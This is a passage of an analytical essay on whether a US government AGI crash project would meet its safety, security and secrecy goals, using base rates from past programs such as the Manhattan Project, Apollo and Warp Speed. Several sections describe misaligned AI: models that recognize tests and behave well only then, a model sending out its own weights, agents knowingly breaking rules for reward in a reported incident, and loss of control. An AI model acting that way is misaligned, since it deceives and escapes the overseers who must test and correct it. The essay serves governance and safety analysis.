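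The Manhattan Project also relied on private companies. According to Poneman's history, President Roosevelt enlisted companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide because he knew that the government lacked the technical and managerial ability to build the bomb alone. By Wellerstein's figures, about 80 percent of the money went to the production sites at Hanford and Oak Ridge, where contractors did much of the work, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos. Unlike DuPont's plutonium, however, AI is already sold to the public, and AI companies' products, customers and investors make it harder to hide what the companies can do.

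Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks money is the main difference between AI and the earlier state programs. He repeats his Financial Times argument that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" drive today's dangerous technologies, and cites a colleague's observation that ending the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. This is a strong objection on safety, because the programs with the best records had someone willing to stop the work. A government that took over an AI company might feel less financial pressure to continue, or it might worry about a crash even more than the company did.

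Tooze also complains that people choose historical analogies with reassuring endings. That is a fair criticism of anyone who cites only the Moon landing, but it applies less to the ten-program count, which has three full successes in sixteen tests.

On safety, Gibbons notes that a president who orders a nuclear launch kills people directly, whereas the head of an AI company releases a model that other people may later use to cause mass harm. The vaccine programs are the nearest precedent, though not a close one, since they also gave a product to millions of people and had to watch for harm afterward. People could not use a vaccine to attack others, as they might use a model to attack a power grid. Regulators could also halt vaccinations, but no one can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

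In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer Apollo as a model partly because AGI would have uses across the whole economy. They expect attempts to restrict knowledge about AGI to fail, and they think a secret military project would make the public distrust AI. Their argument mostly concerns secrecy, and they are probably right that the basic methods have spread too far to hide. But they also want to protect expensive models from theft. Apollo had no such goal, so its record is no evidence about whether an open program could prevent theft.

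### Copying the finished product

A thief who stole a bomb design still had to build the bomb, but one who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run the model, far fewer than training it takes. Hatz notes that researchers who compare chips with uranium concede this difference, because nothing in nuclear technology corresponds to releasing trained weights.

The objection suggests that the security record is too reassuring as a guide to AI. Theft shortened the American nuclear monopoly by perhaps a fifth to a third, but the theft of a model's weights on the day training finished could erase nearly all of its owner's lead. A thief without many chips would still get less use out of the model than its owner, though Chessen and Martell think China could partly make up for its shortage of advanced chips by using more older ones.

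Weights may be easier to guard than a bomb design, though. Fuchs carried the important parts of the design in his head, but a leading model's weights fill a very large file, so a data center can limit how much data leaves and raise an alarm when someone tries to send too much. The ability to copy weights therefore increases the damage from a successful theft but doesn't clearly make theft more likely. An employee can still memorize the ideas behind a model.

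### A system that acts against its makers

The most serious objection to applying the safety record to AI is that none of the ten programs built a product that could pursue aims of its own. Reactors and rockets failed in ways their designers had not foreseen, but they did not look for ways around the safety rules. An AI system might do so if it is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those its makers intended.

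Nuclear command offers a partial precedent for military AI. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, imagines armed forces in which AI has replaced most officers and soldiers, so that a single hack, coup plotter or misaligned system could subvert a decisive share of the force. Nuclear states faced a similar concentration of power. They authenticate orders with codes and limit how many weapons any one part of the system can reach, and some require more than one person to approve a launch. Torges expects leaders to accept codes and limits on reach readily, since these protect their own control, but to resist shared approval because it restrains them. The precedent is only partial because nuclear safeguards were not designed for weapons that might try to defeat them, as a misaligned AI system might.

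Klaus Fuchs may be a closer parallel to an AI model than any machine is. He passed his security checks and did excellent work while serving a purpose that his managers took about eight years to discover. Developers have some advantages over the people who vetted him, because they can test a model in thousands of invented situations and examine its internal workings. But a capable model may recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. Parnas argued that no test of missile defense software could fully reproduce its first real use, and the same applies to AI.

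One way to handle the gap is to estimate the new danger separately:

chance of safety = chance of avoiding familiar harms × chance of avoiding serious harm from misaligned AI

The second chance assumes that the project has avoided the familiar harms. If the first is 30 percent, the ten-program estimate, then the overall chance is 24 percent if we suppose the second is 80 percent, and 15 percent if we suppose it is 50 percent. The record is evidence only about the first number, and it may understate that number, since an AGI project would not produce nuclear fallout. Misalignment could also defeat a security goal, for instance if a model sent its own weights to someone outside the project.

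### Disasters that nobody would survive to record

If a past technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record the disaster. Some writers conclude that the historical record makes such disasters look rarer than they are. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom applied this reasoning to fears that particle collisions might destroy the Earth. They argued that observers always find that their own species has survived so far, so survival is poor evidence that the danger is small.

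Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. In one of his examples, David looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None has died of a heart attack, but that isn't evidence for the diet, because he chose people who were still alive. If he had instead randomly picked ten young people on the diet and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for it. Thomas argues that humanity's survival is similarly evidence that the rate of disasters is low. Past disasters do look too rare to anyone who takes survival for granted, but in his analysis the evidence from survival cancels out this bias.

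Even if Thomas is right, ten programs are too few to provide much evidence about the risk of human extinction. Suppose one theory puts the chance that a crash program ends humanity at 1 in 10 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The chance of surviving all ten is 35 percent on the first theory and 99 percent on the second, so survival is almost three times as likely on the second. If the first theory put the chance at 1 in 100, survival would be only 1.1 times as likely on the second. Most of the ten programs also had no plausible way to end humanity. Thomas grants that we have little evidence about catastrophes of a new kind. The objection affects only the most extreme part of the safety goal, but the record is of little use for judging that part.

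### Development that speeds itself up

The historian Garton Ash (2026) reports in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that experts in Silicon Valley expect "recursive self-improvement" within a couple of years, meaning that AI would train each new generation of AI, making progress self-reinforcing. By contrast, bombs did not help design better bombs, and the safety checks in the ten programs worked at the speed of human institutions.

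In 1976, officials took up to a month to stop the swine flu vaccinations after the first Minnesota report. If AI made research ten times faster, developers could do as much as ten months of ordinary research in that time, and warnings might arrive too late to help. But a government that controlled the computers could hold back each new model until reviewers finished with it, much as the FDA held back the COVID-19 vaccines, and AI could speed up the reviewers' work too. Whether leaders would accept the delay depends largely on how close they think their rivals are.

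Faster AI progress has mixed effects on security. A stolen model would go out of date sooner, but the thief could use it to speed up their own research.

### Choosing whichever class suits one's view

Forecasters sometimes call arguments over which comparison to use "reference class tennis". One person compares AGI with past technologies that frightened people and turned out fine, while another compares it with the arrival of a more intelligent species, which went badly for other species. Each can keep answering the other with a new comparison, and both can say they are taking the outside view.

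The dispute is mostly about the first step in reference class forecasting, choosing the class. Defenders of the method say that any reasonable class is a useful check on wishful thinking. Critics reply that attaching a percentage to a loose analogy makes it seem more reliable than it is. Both have a point, and the ten programs show how much freedom forecasters have in choosing a class.

| Class | Programs that fully met their safety goal | Estimate by Laplace's version |
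|---|---|---|
| All programs that tested a safety goal | 2 of 8 | 30% |
| Those that tried to stay secret | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Those that did not | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Atomic bomb programs | 0 of 3 | 20% |

The starting estimate for an AGI project is 17 percent if it is classed as a secret program and 50 percent if it is classed as an open one, so pessimists and optimists can each choose the class that suits them. Using several classes and stating the weight given to each addresses this problem. For example, someone who thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the project would be secret gets a combined estimate of 25 percent. Critics can then dispute the 75 percent directly.

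### One adjustment, in odds

Forecasters should also state how far they move from the starting rate and why. Odds make this easier. A 30 percent chance of success means odds of 3 to 7. By Bayes's theorem, which Thomas uses in his own argument, new evidence changes the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the project succeeds ÷ chance of the evidence if it fails)

Learning that an AGI project will have someone with the power and the will to stop work over a safety concern would raise the estimated chance that it fully meets its safety goals from 30 percent to about 56 percent. Both programs that fully met their safety goals, Warp Speed and naval reactors, had such a person or agency. Of the six that fell short, arguably only the swine flu program had one. Adding to each group one imaginary program that had one and one that didn't, as in Laplace's version, gives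 a 3 in 4 chance of having one among programs that met their goals and a 2 in 8 chance among the rest. The first chance is three times the second, so the odds of meeting the goals rise from 3:7 to 9:7.

This factor of three is shaky. If Apollo is also counted as having a check, because of those NASA added after the fire, the factor is two and the chance is 46 percent. The check was also easy to pick out once the results were known, so its effect probably looks larger than it is. Both successes were open programs, so a forecaster who has already raised the estimate for openness should not also apply the whole factor.

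### Safety, security and secrecy

For safety, the record is a reasonable guide to familiar failures, such as managers who skip a test to meet a deadline or ignore a warning from below. It is almost no help in estimating the risk of misaligned AI or human extinction. A forecaster could start near 30 percent for the familiar harms and adjust for the project's checks. The 30 percent is not the chance that AGI would be safe, because it leaves out the new dangers, which the forecaster would have to estimate from evidence about AI itself.

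The security record carries over better. Like the bomb programs, an AGI project would face capable foreign spies, depend on scarce experts and have trouble recognizing a disloyal one. The starting estimate of 33 percent is probably too high for a project whose secrets a major rival badly wants, since the Soviet Union got what it wanted from both bomb programs it targeted.

How well secrecy would work depends on what the government wants to hide. It could hardly conceal that the United States is pursuing advanced AI, and the private industry around the project would make its general methods hard to hide too. The project's progress would be easier to hide, because the government could use a new model internally without announcing it. The Soviet bomb program kept its progress from the CIA until the first test. Past programs usually kept some secrets and lost others, and that is a sensible forecast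 for AGI too, though the secrets might last for months instead of years.

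## What the record implies for particular AGI project proposals

Some proposals for an AGI project depend more on government competence than others. A government that postpones decisions about safety should expect to do about as well as crash programs usually have, while one that commits to strong checks at the start has some reason to expect better.

### Four proposals

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave the least detail. Its 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-like program was the top recommendation of 32, according to MeriTalk, and envisioned AGI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The same report proposed measures against Chinese industrial espionage. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, these cover Chinese investment in biotech companies, imports of certain technologies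 and Chinese investors' seats on company boards. The plutonium bomb's design leaked from the Manhattan Project without any foreign investment, and none of these measures would stop a hacker or a disloyal employee from copying model weights.

The commission left the rest to the executive branch, so there is no planned safety check to justify raising the safety estimate for familiar harms above its starting rate of about 30 percent. The security estimate should be below its starting rate of 33 percent.

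"IV. The Project", from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), is more a forecast than a plan. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, though not necessarily through outright nationalization. He expected the leading companies to "voluntarily" merge their efforts, perhaps under defense contracts, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

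Aschenbrenner's main argument for a government project is security. He thinks a private company probably could not stop Chinese intelligence services once they made stealing the weights their top priority, and that this alone is enough to require a government project. Researchers on the project would face extreme vetting and constant monitoring. The Manhattan Project also watched its staff closely and still lost its most important design to the Soviet Union, so its record supports Aschenbrenner's view of the threat better than his remedy. Government security could be better than a startup's and still be inadequate.

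Aschenbrenner argues that competing companies would skip safety precautions, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to make its AI safe. He imagines officials who must decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests look ambiguous, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights. Soviet managers had much less at stake when they launched Soyuz 1 after three failed tests. Aschenbrenner admits he is "not confident that a government project would be competent" at such decisions. His safety argument also depends on his security argument, because once a rival has the weights, the project has little lead left.

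For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris, brothers who run the AI security firm Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers and AI researchers. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. They thought security had improved somewhat but could not withstand a determined state, and that data centers and their supply chains also had serious weaknesses. Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and the published version is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check it. It is good evidence that insiders were worried in early 2025, but weaker evidence of how often thefts succeeded.

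Harris and Harris want to secure the research before speeding it up, since faster American progress would otherwise help China as much as the United States. General Groves usually chose speed when it conflicted with security. They also want the government to delay China's work and to run offensive counterintelligence from the first day. They don't expect to hide the project's existence, because everyone they asked agreed that its energy use would reveal it. Their secrecy goal is therefore more modest than those of the bomb programs, and probably more realistic.

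Ideas would be harder to protect than weights. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. The proposed answer is strict vetting, with close attention to family and financial ties to China. The project would lose talent as a result, because one senior researcher estimated that well over half of the staff doing such research were born abroad. Vetting would probably also miss some spies, since the atomic spies Hall, Greenglass, Koval and Seborer were all born in the United States.

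The government's role in this plan would be fairly narrow. Harris and Harris think the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee the project, but most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could run it well day to day. Companies would build the models, investors would share the profits, and the government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the AI. This arrangement looks more like Operation Warp Speed than Los Alamos. But an Energy Department in charge of the project would want it to win and would also have to judge its safety, whereas the FDA judged vaccines that others had made. Rickover was unusual in managing both jobs.

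*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features to make such a project less dangerous if it happens. It takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. Most of the features address a problem that at least one past program had.

| Feature | What it would do | Closest case in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Make staff report dangerous capabilities and let them dissent formally | Inspectors found bad joints on USS *Thresher*, but nobody with the power to stop the submarine acted |
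| Pause protocols | Halt work at set thresholds until staff can make a case that it is safe | The FDA withheld COVID-19 vaccines until it had two months of follow-up data |
| Board oversight | Give outside experts legal power to block a new model | The Navy's SUBSAFE program gave safety staff a veto over managers |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have a separate team estimate the chance of catastrophe | NASA ended a risk analysis because its administrator feared the numbers |
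| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and plan for crises such as theft | The Manhattan Project continued after Germany had decided against an all-out effort |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries obey an AI treaty | None among the ten programs |
| Automated research plan | Limit what AI systems may do when they carry out the research | None among the ten programs |

The reporting rules are the most concrete. Staff would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed capability, and whenever "effective compute" grew by a set multiple. Effective compute is the computing used in training, adjusted for gains from better algorithms. At the time, OpenAI tested its models each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an alert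 system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Speed would not have helped *Thresher*, though, because nobody had to act on the test results. The board is therefore the most important of the seven features. Both programs that fully met their safety goals had someone who could stop the work, and Congress would give the board binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. It is less clear that the board would use this power against a president who thought China was a few months behind. Even when the race was against a virus rather than another country, the White House held up the FDA's two-month rule before giving way.

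### Arguments against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual premises for a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, are reasons not to race. The premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centers before the project finished. The United States could escape that danger if China did not understand the stakes, but that would contradict the second premise. It could also escape if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely at this scale, or if China believed it could win the race, in which case China might win.

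They see two more dangers even if no war breaks out. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If the makers kept control, the few people in charge would have more power at home than courts or legislatures could easily restrain.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, both sides would most like nobody to race, and each races only for fear that the other will. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 to a government, racing alone is worth 2, racing together is worth 1, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back,

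value of restraint = 3*p*

value of racing = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half, so inspections would change what a government should do if they raised its confidence in its rival from 40 to 60 percent.

This argument applies only to people who expect AGI to give a decisive advantage. An official who expects large but gradual benefits has less reason to fear an attack, but also less reason to want a crash program. Cooperation with rivals would also require inspections that both sides trust. None of the national security professionals Harris and Harris interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and the brothers thought tamper-proof monitoring on chips was years away.

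*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four scenarios, including a national project, on four risks. Barnett and Scher are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction likely if superintelligence is built soon.

| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt, with the means to enforce it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
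| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgments, not based on success rates, and someone who thinks AI will be easy to control would change the first column. By these ratings, a national project would reduce misuse because fewer people could get the models, but it would be no better than private development at keeping control of the AI and worse on the risks of war and bad government. Barnett and Scher also list seven things a project would have to get right, from keeping its lead to preventing an authoritarian power grab. If each had an independent 80 percent chance, the chance of getting all seven right would be 21 percent. They are probably not independent, since a project with a long lead could spend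 more time on safety work.

### Races that rivals were not running

Fear of a rival can start a crash program even when the rival is hardly trying. In 1939 Leo Szilard drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German work on uranium. The fear was reasonable, since German scientists had discovered fission. But it took the Allies until late 1944 to find good evidence that Germany had decided against an all-out effort. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos, while nearly everyone else stayed. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 colleagues unsuccessfully petitioned against using the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender.

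Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, joined the RAND Corporation in the late 1950s to help prevent a Soviet surprise attack. Secret American estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By Ellsberg's account, he learned in 1961 that intelligence agencies had found four, while the United States had about forty. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing about production, and the United States had sped up its own missile program in response.

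Apollo is a less obvious example. Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, but Soviet leaders did not order one until 1964. The United States was at first racing a rival that had not decided to compete, and its program may have helped persuade Soviet leaders to join the race.

These cases can't show how often governments wrongly believe they are in a race, because people remember them for that mistake. Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals, as the CIA did when it predicted that the first Soviet bomb would come four years later than it did.

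People now disagree about China in much the same way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than surrounded nuclear weapons, and the US government has let China buy some advanced Nvidia chips under certain conditions, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. Harris and Harris think China is already pushing as hard as it can. They cite its announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI infrastructure (about $137 billion at market exchange rates) and reports that the AI company DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports. Both are consistent with a race to superintelligence, but also with a country that wants a strong AI industry and wants to keep its engineers.

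Rendall and colleagues also doubt that an American lead would bring the safety Aschenbrenner hopes for. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, and then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. The United States would also have to want such rules, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

The United States could check whether the race is real before paying for a crash program. Even Harris and Harris, who take the Chinese threat very seriously, want better intelligence on Chinese AI, partly because it might let the United States choose not to build superintelligence.

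### Compared with what?

A 30 percent chance of fully meeting its safety goals counts against a government project only if the alternative would do better. If private companies had a 20 percent chance, the project would be an improvement, and if they had a 40 percent chance, it would be a mistake on this count. Urgent private programs don't seem to have been scored in a comparable way, so only the government side of the comparison has even a rough base rate.

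The safety evidence from private companies is not reassuring. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations in August 2026 of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They treat it as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, and add that leading systems can often detect when someone is testing them. A government project would probably have the same problems, because it would hire many of the same researchers and use the same methods. Unlike a single company, it could make every team in the country wait, but officials who believed they were racing China would have reasons to hurry.

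Governments probably have more to offer on security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. But a government can help without taking over. Harris and Harris recommend that agencies share warnings about threats with AI companies and that the National Security Agency help secure their software, whether or not a national project goes ahead. A government project should therefore be compared with companies that have this help, not with companies as they were in early 2025.

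A government project could keep its progress quieter than companies with products to sell, which might slow rivals but would also keep outside scientists from finding mistakes. An international limit would instead need openness, since inspectors would have to see large data centers. Barnett and Scher rate a halt as the safest option but say it would be difficult to set up. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms could eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, in which case inspecting large data centers would not be enough.

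Success on one goal can also make another harder. Suppose China would need 24 months to match the best American model without theft, but could catch up at once by stealing the weights. If there is a 60 percent chance that the weights are stolen from private companies, the expected American lead is 0.4 × 24, or 9.6 months. Suppose a government project would cut the chance of theft to 30 percent, but China would respond with its own crash program and need only 12 months. The expected lead would then fall to 0.7 × 12, or 8.4 months.

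| Situation | Chance of theft | Lead if no theft | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies, China not racing | 60% | 24 months | 9.6 months |
| Government project, China races in response | 30% | 12 months | 8.4 months |
| Private companies, China racing anyway | 60% | 12 months | 4.8 months |
| Government project, China racing anyway | 30% | 12 months | 8.4 months |
| Private companies with government security help, China not racing | 30% | 24 months | 16.8 months |

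With these invented numbers, a project could halve the risk of theft and still shorten the American lead. If China is racing anyway, the same project lengthens the lead by more than three months. Whether China is racing anyway can therefore matter as much as how well the government guards its secrets. The best result comes from protecting private companies without provoking China, if that is possible.

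### What Washington is doing

As of early December 2026, the US government has not announced an AGI project. The Genesis Mission is described in the language of a crash program but does not have the budget of one. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reported in July that several agencies were contributing. The first 278 projects involved 342 institutions and included $60 million for AI in nuclear energy, according to *US DOE Unveils 278 AI-Driven Science Projects Under Genesis Mission* (2026). In October, the Energy Department announced $159 million in second-phase awards, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026). Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research money to it, according to Zhang.

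Even if the government spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be one sixteenth of the $80 billion a year that Levin and Maas calculated for a Manhattan-scale effort, and less than 2 percent of the $300 billion that Harris and Harris gave as the largest cloud companies' expected infrastructure spending in 2025.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026, leaves development in private hands. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

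The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed on with a White House task force in December. By December 31, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX should each form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they should have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who can only report a problem is also a weaker check than the FDA was during Warp Speed.

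Other proposals would change who owns AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for public AI, meaning models that governments develop as an alternative to private companies' models. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to hold equity in AI companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes government control of AI.

Ownership matters less for safety than the power to stop work. A government that owned a fifth of a company might collect dividends without seeing the results of any safety test, while a regulator with no shares could block a dangerous model. Public shareholding could weaken regulation if officials came to depend on the dividends. The record contains evidence for both sides of the debate over public ownership. The synthetic fuels program supports critics who expect politicians to back the wrong technology, but the naval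 reactor program shows that a government can run a dangerous technology carefully for decades.

| Proposal or policy | Does the state direct or mainly fund it? | Urgent? | Spending far above the field's past level? | Resembles a crash program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's 2024 recommendation | Yes | Yes | Probably, but it gave no budget | Yes |
| Aschenbrenner's project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
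| Harris and Harris's project | It directs, but investors pay for much of it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genesis Mission | Yes | Yes, in official language | No | Partly |
| White House accord | No | Somewhat | No | No |
| Public AI models | Yes | Not necessarily | Depends on the budget | Only if leaders rush it |
| Public equity in AI companies | Not necessarily | No | No | No |

Genesis could become an AGI project more easily than any other existing program. It already has presidential backing and the Energy Department's laboratories, so Congress would mainly have to give it a much larger budget and a new goal.
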